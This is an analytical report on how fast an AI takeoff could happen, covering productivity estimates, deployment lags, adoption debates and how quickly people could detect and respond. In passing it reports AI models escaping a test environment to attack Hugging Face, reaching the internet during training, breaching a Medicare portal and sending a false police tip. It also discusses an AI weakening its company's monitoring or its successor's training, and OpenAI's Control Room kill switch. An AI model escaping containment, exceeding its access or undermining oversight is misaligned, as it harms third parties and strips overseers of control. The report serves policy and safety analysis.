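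This example assumes each project needs a fixed amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considers what happens when researchers can adapt. If code takes little effort to produce, they can use it in place of other work by writing more tests and trying ideas they would once have argued about. In every model Kwa tried, a researcher with eight times as much code has more than twice the effective output. In one standard formula, where code and other work count equally and each can partly replace the other, output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

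The result depends on whether the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and on whether code can replace other work. A commenter under Kwa's note points out that if code couldn't replace other work, and that work used to take half of researchers' time, they could have produced at most twice as much useful code. The eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers have changed how they work or that much of the extra code is of little use. Another commenter's experience fits the second explanation, since their team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

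A survey by METR (2026) separates these effects by asking people about both speed and value. Speed is how much less time a task takes. Value is how much more the person, the team or its leaders would say the work is worth. Someone who finishes ten minor analyses in the time one used to take has gained a lot of speed, but perhaps not much value.

Even if AI makes each researcher more productive, the company may not speed up by the same factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test of Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. To pass, the company should be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Even if AI passed the test, the faster staff would still share the same chips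 and wait for the same training runs.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on the growth equation. If 3.1 agent-workdays were worth as much as 3.1 human ones, AI would have raised OpenAI's research labour about fourfold. Software progress would then be about seven times as fast with Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40, but only about 1.5 times as fast with the λ of 0.31 that an eightfold first jump implies. None of the companies has reported a speedup close to sevenfold. The lower λ therefore looks much more realistic, though this isn't proof, because agents are worth less per hour than people on many tasks.

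### Forecasts of when it starts and how long it lasts

Many people read METR's assessment as a reason to expect automation sooner. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

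These forecasts are about when a takeoff starts and give little information about how long it lasts. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports another kind of forecast from Paul Christiano, who told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Such a takeover could follow a slow takeoff that begins now or a fast one that begins in 2029. The table lists the dates beside the main estimates of takeoff length from earlier sections.

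| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | late 2026 | near-full automation of research at Anthropic | plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | an automated AI researcher | a goal for March 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | an AI takeover | high risk within three years |
| Davidson (2023) | AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do all of them | median of about three years |
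| Davidson (2023) | AI that does all those tasks as well as a professional | superintelligence | best guess of less than a year |
| Forethought | AI that does all AI research | more than three years of progress | about 60% chance within one year |

The periods in the first three rows start today, so each month without automation uses up some of the time they allow. The periods in the last three start with an achievement that may not have happened yet. Adding Davidson's best guess to Todd's date would put superintelligence before the end of 2028, but this combines the more aggressive end of one forecast with the middle of another. AI that automates Anthropic's research may also be less capable than professionals in other fields.

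METR's result affects the expected length of a takeoff, though perhaps not in the direction most readers assumed. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate was that when AI takes over research, software would improve eight times as fast as it did in 2020–2024. They also assume that software used to provide half of Anthropic's progress. If so, and if the overall pace has doubled while chips contribute no more than they did, Anthropic's software must be improving about three times as fast as before.

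This comparison is rough because the baseline years differ. But if software progress is already three times as fast, a later rise to eight times would be less than another tripling. People would have seen part of the jump early, spread over a year or more, which would give them more warning before the fastest part. The total change and the time for the later feedback loop would be the same.

This is reassuring only if AI takes over the remaining work gradually. If the last few tasks hold research back, progress could stay at two or three times the old rate for a while and then jump when AI learns to do them.

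### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks most forecasts exaggerate what AI can do in real work. A METR chart shows the length of the tasks AI can complete with a 50% or 80% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Forecasters often extend the chart's trend, and some project that by 2027 AI will work alone on tasks that would take a person years.

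Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares those lines with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than on benchmarks, because real work is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He argues that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so they leave out much of what makes research difficult.

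METR's assessment doesn't refute this, because it found faster progress on the kind of well-specified task that Naam considers misleading, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to messier work. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A benchmark index can also understate progress, and METR mentions evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

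Naam argued in September that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR's November figures allow a very rough independent estimate of how much AI has sped up software progress. Suppose Anthropic's software efficiency used to double every 4.5 months. At three times that pace, it would have doubled about eight times in the past year. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, software progress was about 2.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

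The loop can sustain itself only if AI speeds up research enough to offset improvements getting harder to find. With Chan and colleagues' β of about 1, research speed has to double each time efficiency doubles. Efficiency doubled eight times, but AI's help produced only 1.1 doublings in research speed. That makes the loop about seven times too weak, which is within Naam's range.

But this result is hard to reconcile with what happened at Anthropic. If β were about 1, extra people and chips would have had to supply the other seven doublings within a year, and it isn't credible that hiring and new data centres made research 128 times faster. Either Anthropic's software improved much less than its benchmark scores suggest, or improvements are getting harder more slowly than that β implies. With a β of 0.22, which goes with the lower λ, the loop would be only about 1.6 times too weak.

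The estimate also describes a year in which people did most of the research, and the loop gets stronger as AI takes over more tasks. The loop is far too weak to accelerate by itself today, but Chan and colleagues' values imply that it would be strong enough at full automation. Naam's evidence matters most for how soon that could happen. If AI still needs regular human help with tasks of a few hours, as it does at OpenAI, it is far from being able to run research projects that last for months.

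## How long would new AI take to affect the world outside the laboratory?

A new model affects the world in stages. The developer's own staff and AI agents use it first, then the public gets access, and then firms and physical industry reorganise their work around it. Each stage has its own deployment lag, the delay between when the model exists and when it is used. The lag for internal use can now be as short as a day, and the lag for public release is usually weeks or months. For very capable AI, estimates of the lag for adoption by firms and industry run from about a year to several decades.

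### Use inside the company

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how short the lag before internal use can be. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. Anthropic wanted to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own computer systems. The model passed, and Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026.

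OpenAI took more precautions with GPT-6 Astra. The model had to pass safety tests and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI had already found, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, new kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to that model while it worked on the failures.

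The internal lag is the only one of the three that directly slows AI research, since a model can't help with research until researchers or their agents use it. Early access can also be valuable. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, as saying that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it had raised productivity so much that some plans were brought forward by six months. But he said this two days after the launch, when OpenAI had a strong incentive to praise the model.

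### The release of Mythos and Fable

The public first heard of Mythos in late March, when a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

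In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic wanted defenders to have this ability before attackers did. Cost was another reason to wait. In the leaked drafts, Anthropic called the model very expensive to run and said it would make it much more efficient before any general release.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the company's first Mythos-class model for general use. Fable 5 is a new model, not a later version of Mythos Preview, so the public waited 15 weeks for a model of that class rather than for Mythos Preview itself.

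Anthropic released the new model in two forms. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that detect requests about risky subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model answers instead.

One classifier especially relevant to a takeoff covers the development of leading AI systems, including pretraining software and chip design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company didn't want to speed up rivals whose safeguards might be weaker. The June release therefore gave the public a Mythos-class model whose help with AI research was limited, while Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos 5 heavily for coding and generating data.

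The delay between developing a model and releasing it varies a lot. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* adds that companies have since tended to release models soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition. Astra fits this pattern, since OpenAI was running experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July and released Astra on 3 September. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 model releases and notes that companies have sometimes released models later in the EU and UK than elsewhere, or not released them there at all.

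Some models never reach the public. In August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, a model the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 isn't proof of a new policy.

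By November, the gap between unreleased and public models seemed to be widening. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Public events support the first claim, as an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

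Researchers are divided about what companies will do with AI that can do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. One interviewee suggested that companies would train smaller models to imitate the best one and sell those instead. Others thought leaks, a culture of boasting and the need for revenue would make secrecy difficult.

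A company that withholds an ability also can't keep it from the public for long if others catch up. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's capability index. They are probably further behind the best unreleased models.

### Faster progress behind a release lag

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public release, because the way a company uses its best models today affects which models the public gets later, and when. If AI did all the research, making the public wait 15 weeks for every new model would not slow capability takeoff. The wait might even speed it up, since the company could run experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers.

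Over several years, a release lag could slow AI research by reducing the money available for chips. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. A company that stopped releasing models would lose much of this growth. If the takeoff took only a few months, though, the company could rely on the chips it already had.

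The same release lag also hides more progress as research speeds up. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, then by the time a model reaches the public after 15 weeks, the company's latest software is about 1.7 times as efficient. If progress is ten times as fast, it is about 200 times as efficient.

This delay could take away much of the public's warning. In the 17-month example, seeing every advance 15 weeks late would cut outsiders' time to respond from six and a half months to about three. With a ten-month lag like o1's, they would see the first clear signal after the takeoff was over.

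A growing lag is misleading in another way. Suppose a company finishes two models four months apart. It releases the first after six weeks, but holds the second for 15 weeks because it is more dangerous. The public sees the models about six months apart and may conclude that progress has slowed.

Companies can reduce this problem by describing models they haven't released. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, a long document about its abilities and risks, although most people couldn't use the model. This gave the public detailed information nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. But even an immediate release wouldn't show outsiders how much of a company's research AI was doing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that the public and governments have a strong interest in how independently AI works inside companies, whether or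 not the same model is publicly available.

Holding back Mythos also gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before criminals could use a similar model. A release lag can help people prepare for the misuse of AI, but it can also leave them less time to notice that AI research is accelerating.

### The case that adoption takes decades

The best-known argument that AI will be adopted slowly is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

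Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a Jotwell review, creating a better language model is invention, building a useful legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most recent progress in generative AI has been invention. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built with it are useful.

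New tools spread slowly partly because people have to change how they work before the tools help them much. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign buildings arranged around a central steam engine.

Radiology is a more recent example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at the job. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This shows that AI can spread through a profession without replacing its workers. The example is weaker evidence about future AI that could do a radiologist's whole job, because most of today's medical models do one narrow task each.

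AI companies' revenue is growing rapidly, so customers are clearly not waiting decades to buy AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this apparent objection in a later guide to their argument, which daily.dev summarises. They say that people can get access to AI instantly and still need a long time to integrate it into their work. Revenue measures what customers spend, so it can't show how far they have reorganised their work.

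The guide also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard to compromise with people who expect something like the *AI 2027* scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations and institutions set the pace of adoption, so better models change it only a little. Their opponents think that AI can become capable enough to remove many of the obstacles to adoption itself.

A superhuman AI could speed up its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, training the staff and planning the reorganisation. New firms could also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change. Neither would help much where a regulator has to approve each use, or where customers can't easily switch to a competitor.

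### Teaching AI the rest of the world's jobs

Even AI that is superhuman at AI research wouldn't automatically be able to run an insurance office or maintain a paper mill. The data for many jobs doesn't exist in a form that AI companies can use, which could make adoption slow even if every firm wanted AI immediately.

Davidson argues in Forethought's September 2026 essay that new AI might take only months to affect the world outside the laboratory. Davidson assumes that a software intelligence explosion has already happened and that the resulting AI can learn from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Today's AI would need vast numbers of examples to learn every job.

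If so, collecting the data wouldn't take long. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras, producing more than 300 years of work experience in four months. AI would still have to learn some skills more slowly, by following the only person who does a particular job.

Davidson argues that a learning method that works on computer tasks could also work in a messy workplace. He thinks people who doubt this confuse trained models with the methods that train them. The learning method behind AlphaZero can master both chess and Go, even though a program that has learned only chess can't play Go. Human learning also works in fields that evolution never shaped it for. Developers could test whether a method transfers by creating it on one set of computer tasks, then trying it on very different ones and on some real jobs.

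Davidson is more worried that firms will refuse to share their data. A firm's special knowledge may keep it ahead, and AI trained on that knowledge could help its competitors. An AI company might offer more for the data than the firm could earn from it alone, or train a separate AI that only that firm could use. These deals could still fail because of distrust, legal barriers or resistance from employees who expect to lose their jobs. But once one firm in a competitive industry has adopted AI, the others will find it hard not to do the same. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

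Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents several people who expect much longer delays. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects AI will need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI companies, says the supply of top experts to hire is limited and rushing the work produces poor data.

Patel and McIntyre have good evidence about current methods, but Davidson assumes that much better ones will exist by then. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, makes an objection that applies even with better methods. He imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thinks that AI would need months of recordings to start, that the first attempt would fail, and that people would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects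 many such small delays to add several years to a takeoff.

Davidson's 300 years of experience also come from 1,000 people recording the same four months. If a mistake in managing a factory shows up only after two years, no recording will contain both the decision and its result. Recording more people over those four months wouldn't help, though AI could learn such work from old records or from general principles.

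### How many years of technical progress would fit into one?

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She would measure how many years' worth of progress, at the pace of the past 20 years, these fields would then make in each calendar year.

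People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will become vastly superhuman within months through better software. Physical technology would hardly improve during those months, so the world outside the laboratory would look much the same. AI would then need only months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries.

On the slow view, AI can accelerate its own progress only after robots have automated the physical side of AI, including chip production. The change would still take just a few years, but people would see physical signs of it before AI could do all scientific work. Sceptics expect no takeoff. They think AI might speed up research modestly, or only keep it at its present pace as discoveries get harder.

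Cotra thinks people who expect AGI equally soon can disagree so much about the danger because they disagree about how much AI would speed up physical research. If a six-month lead in AI brings a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on all the others. The same six months would matter far less if AI sped up physical research only slightly.

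Experiments are the main obstacle to very fast physical progress. Suppose a new battery material takes four years to develop, two spent thinking and two spent making and testing samples. AI that did all the thinking instantly would only halve the time. To fit a century of progress into a year, the whole process would have to take about two weeks.

Superhuman AI could shorten testing by running many tests at once, replacing some with computer simulations and choosing experiments more likely to succeed. No one knows how much time this could save, and the amount probably differs between fields. Engineers can test a robot's movements in seconds, but they may have to wait for slow chemical changes to find out how a material ages.

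Manufacturing adds another delay. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories could start printing a new chip design within weeks, but would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. AI might shorten both this delay and the years it takes to build a new factory, especially if robots could do the building and make more robots. A group of robots that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubled every month would take ten months.

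These physical delays can also slow capability takeoff. Setting aside obstacles such as regulation, Davidson and colleagues think better software alone has about a 50% chance of making AI progress accelerate. They put the chance at about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and about 90% if AI and robots also run chip production. If better software isn't enough, AI's abilities can't take off until AI has spread into the chip industry, and that delay would give people more time to respond.

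### Which harms have to wait?

Some harms can't happen until firms have adopted AI, while others need only a capable model and a computer network. The table shows the earliest stage at which each harm could begin.

| Harm | Earliest stage |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack by the AI itself | training or testing |
| Loss of control over an AI that does research inside a company | internal use |
| Criminals using the AI for cyberattacks | public release, unless they steal the model first |
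| Widespread job loss | adoption by firms |
| Robots replacing most factory work | adoption, plus the time to build the robots |

The case in the first row has already happened. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model that was still in testing launched an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fortune, 2026). The attack didn't depend on anyone adopting the model, because Hugging Face's computers were already connected to the internet.

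Loss of control could also begin before release. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that uses AI for research may give it access to the company's code and chips and to the training of the next model. If the AI had harmful aims, it could weaken the company's monitoring or change how its successor learns before any customer had used it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos addressed a milder form of this risk.

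Slow adoption gives some protection against an AI that escaped control, because the AI would have fewer ways to cause physical damage in a world with few robots than in one where AI ran factories and armies. It might still steal money, disrupt services that depend on computers, or persuade people to act for it.

Job losses and industrial change would develop more gradually, and people could follow them in figures for hiring, investment and production. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, governments would have decades to respond to those changes. Governments could have far less time to deal with an AI used only inside the company that built it.

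## Could people notice, decide and act in time?

Even researchers inside an AI company could find it hard to recognise that a takeoff had begun, because accelerating growth looks much like steady growth at first.

### How long the evidence takes to build up

Li and colleagues calculated how quickly a nearly ideal observer could recognise a software intelligence explosion. The observer sees every software improvement as it arrives and knows the usual pace. It only has to decide whether improvements are still arriving at the same average rate or each one is making the next arrive sooner by a known amount. The waits between improvements vary by chance, so a few short ones are weak evidence. The observer therefore chooses in advance how many improvements to wait for, then gives a single verdict, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

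How long this takes depends on how large the improvements are. The table uses Chan and colleagues' values and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to the verdict | Software efficiency by then (start = 1) | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17 | 5.6 months |
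| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 512 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000 | 8 or 9 days |

The last column counts the time until the equation reaches infinity, so the useful time would be shorter.

The observer can reach a verdict sooner when improvements are small and frequent. Each wait between improvements adds evidence and differs more from the steady pattern than the wait before, so the evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement is an eighth as large, the observer needs about four times as many, but they arrive eight times as often, so the verdict takes about half as long.

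In the 17-month example, the first clear signal was three doublings in a row, each quicker than the last. If each doubling is a single discovery that arrives at a random time, steady progress produces that pattern by chance one time in six. The signal is much more reliable if each doubling consists of many small improvements, because the random variation in their timing averages out.

Weaker acceleration takes longer to recognise but also leaves more time. Suppose λ is 0.31, as an eightfold first jump implies, while r is still 1.39 and the jump doesn't happen. With 1% improvements, the observer would need about 20 months to recognise the acceleration and would then have more than four and a half years left.

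Unlike this observer, real observers don't know the usual pace exactly. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that this would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. With 1% improvements, reaching a verdict would then take about nine months, leaving seven and a half months. Real observers also don't know how strong the acceleration would be or when it would start. If they check again after every improvement, they have many chances to raise a false alarm, so they need stronger evidence than someone who checks once.

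A more basic problem is that researchers have to judge which experiments, papers and new models represent real progress. Li and colleagues give an example from mathematics, where checking is unusually easy. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, and a day later the collection's maintainers withdrew three because of a sign error. An observer could count these as 722 discoveries, 372 or some smaller number. Improvements to AI are harder to count, since a method that works in one experiment may add nothing to the next model. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR couldn't tell a one-time change of pace from continuing acceleration.

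Outsiders also learn of improvements late. If the delay were 15 weeks, as it was for the public with Mythos-class models, the ten months in the table's first row would shrink to about six and a half. If each improvement were a doubling, outsiders would reach their verdict after the run was over.

### Signs other than the pace of progress

The observer in this calculation looks only at timing. People inside a company can also see what work AI is doing, and might notice it taking over research before progress speeds up much. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists signs that this is happening. The report comes from a closed workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

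They thought three of the most valuable signs were already fairly easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, how quickly companies' training methods improve (for example, how much less computing they need to reach the same result), and what researchers inside the companies say about their work. Other valuable signs are harder to measure, such as whether AI can handle messy tasks with unclear goals or pick up new skills as it works.

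Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's progress through four levels of research work, from lowest to highest: software and hardware engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction of research. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Data on those levels might appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest using the time AI takes to move through the lower levels to estimate roughly when it will reach the top.

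Some signs of a takeoff would arrive too late to help much. Changes in hiring, for example, could be very slow to appear. If AI took over research quickly, a company's researchers might have little left to do before the company changed whom it hired. Benchmarks can give early warning, because AI usually has an ability before companies put it to use.

Even good data may not settle in advance how fast AI will progress. Workshop participants who expected fast progress saw each newly automated task as a step towards automating the rest. Those who expected slow progress thought AI was automating the tasks easiest to describe and check, so faster progress would only bring it sooner to tasks it couldn't do. Both views fit the same data until AI either gets past those harder tasks or gets stuck on them. People who wait for experts to agree before acting may therefore not act until the takeoff is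 under way.

The research tasks that AI still can't do could help show which of the two views is right. If people keep finding new tasks of this kind, as some participants expected, they will remain central to the work even while progress is fast. If the list keeps getting shorter, full automation is more likely. A company could track this with little effort by asking its researchers every month what they still have to do themselves.

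Toner and colleagues complained that the public depended on whatever companies chose to release. OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed more since then, but companies still choose what the public sees. Toner and colleagues suggest rules requiring companies to disclose more detail to governments than to the public. They also warn that companies that now talk to officials informally might let their lawyers decide what to share if the law set strict requirements.

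### How quickly people have responded so far

Once someone decides to stop an AI, stopping it can take seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November for its research computers. Whenever a research job requests output from a model, the system checks that the job's ID is still authorised. After a stop order, it blocks all further requests from that job. This takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down, no research job gets any output.

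CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

Noticing and deciding can take much longer. On 20 September, seven weeks before OpenAI announced Control Room, a model in training found a gap in the network settings and reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But an automatic stop failed, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

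Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's August rules, which gave staff 30 minutes to show that an alert was false. If they couldn't, they had to pause the run immediately. The stop in September took five times as long as the 30 minutes allowed.

OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It did so because its safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet. When that turned out to be false, the argument no longer held. Writing down such assumptions in advance probably saves time, because staff don't have to begin by debating whether an incident matters.

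Unlike most other responses, a pause stops models from improving while people work on the problem, but only at the company that pauses. In August, OpenAI had already stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down.

Early alerts are most useful when an AI still needs hours or days to do harm. OpenAI tested its new monitoring on a replay of the July attack on Hugging Face. Business Today reports that the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI strengthened its monitoring because of that attack, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would detect an unfamiliar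 attack.

Organisations outside the AI companies can also act within days if they already have a routine for it. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had successfully attacked decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. However, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

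When no such routine exists, even learning about a problem can take months. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Both incidents did little damage, and the website had marked the tip as spam.

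International agreements are even slower. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

The table compares these times with the length of a takeoff. The third column shows how much software efficiency would improve during each response if it doubled about every two weeks, ten times as fast as today.

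| Response | Time it took | Software improvement in that time | Fast enough for a takeoff lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room stops a job after an order | up to 35 seconds | almost none | weeks |
| OpenAI staff stop the September run after the alert | 2.5 hours | about 0.5% | weeks |
| Website owners guard against the PHP flaws, from the release of the fixes | 5 days | about 30% | weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in September | 11 days | 1.7-fold at a rival that continues | weeks, if it starts early |
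| Anthropic detects and reports the false tip | 2 months | about 20-fold | many months |
| Australia learns of the Medicare breach | about 3 months | about 100-fold | many months |
| Governments agree to draft rules on autonomous weapons | 13 years | past all estimated limits | decades |

If a takeoff lasted weeks, people could use only the controls and routines they already had. A company could stop its own models and software developers could fix flaws, but a government that learned about a problem as slowly as Australia did would find out only after the takeoff was over.

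A takeoff lasting months would leave time for companies to pause and for governments to carry out emergency plans they had already written, if companies reported problems within days. New laws would probably come too late. A takeoff lasting several years would leave time for laws and inspections, but not for an agreement that took as long as the one on autonomous weapons.

Governments could take less than 13 years, and might move much faster if they all saw the same danger. During those 13 years, they disagreed about whether they wanted binding rules at all, and no sudden emergency forced them to decide. The three months in Australia would be even easier to shorten, because a company could tell a government about a breach on the day it found out.

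Each of the quick responses dealt with a particular fault or breach, but a takeoff might set off no alarm. Every research job could behave as its designers intended while the research kept speeding up. OpenAI monitors for misbehaviour and security breaches, so someone would have to decide separately what pace of progress should lead to a halt.

### Decisions that have to come early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the scientific, technical and political changes of the past century happening in the ten years after 1925. On that schedule, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24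 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

If everything sped up equally, people would think faster too, so it would be less of a problem than a real takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another comparison, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have a tenth of the usual time to understand the same number of decisions.

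AI advisers could help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think they wouldn't necessarily make institutions much faster. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up a new organisation. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, and finding a successor can take months. In a one-year takeoff, most decision-makers would be people who already had the job when it began, with the knowledge they had by then.

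Some preparation can't be left to a superintelligence, because some dangers arrive before the AI that could deal with them and some opportunities disappear once a takeoff begins. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. After one has won, it has little reason to make the deal. A sceptic could still argue that if AI is safe, people can leave these problems to it, and if it isn't, preparing for them won't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as finding new drugs, where searching by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much better.

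This argument assumes that both countries take superintelligence seriously early enough and that each trusts the other to keep its promise. The first condition is hard to meet because the evidence builds up slowly and experts read it differently. The second may be harder, because the winner could break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention future technology that could enforce such commitments, but that technology might not exist in time.

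They also suggest choosing a trigger point in advance, so that a series of modest advances doesn't pass without anyone reacting. Their example is the point when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. A trigger like this would save time only if people also agreed how to measure it. AI could write most of a company's code well before it did half of the research, so the company and a regulator might argue for months about whether AI had reached the trigger point.

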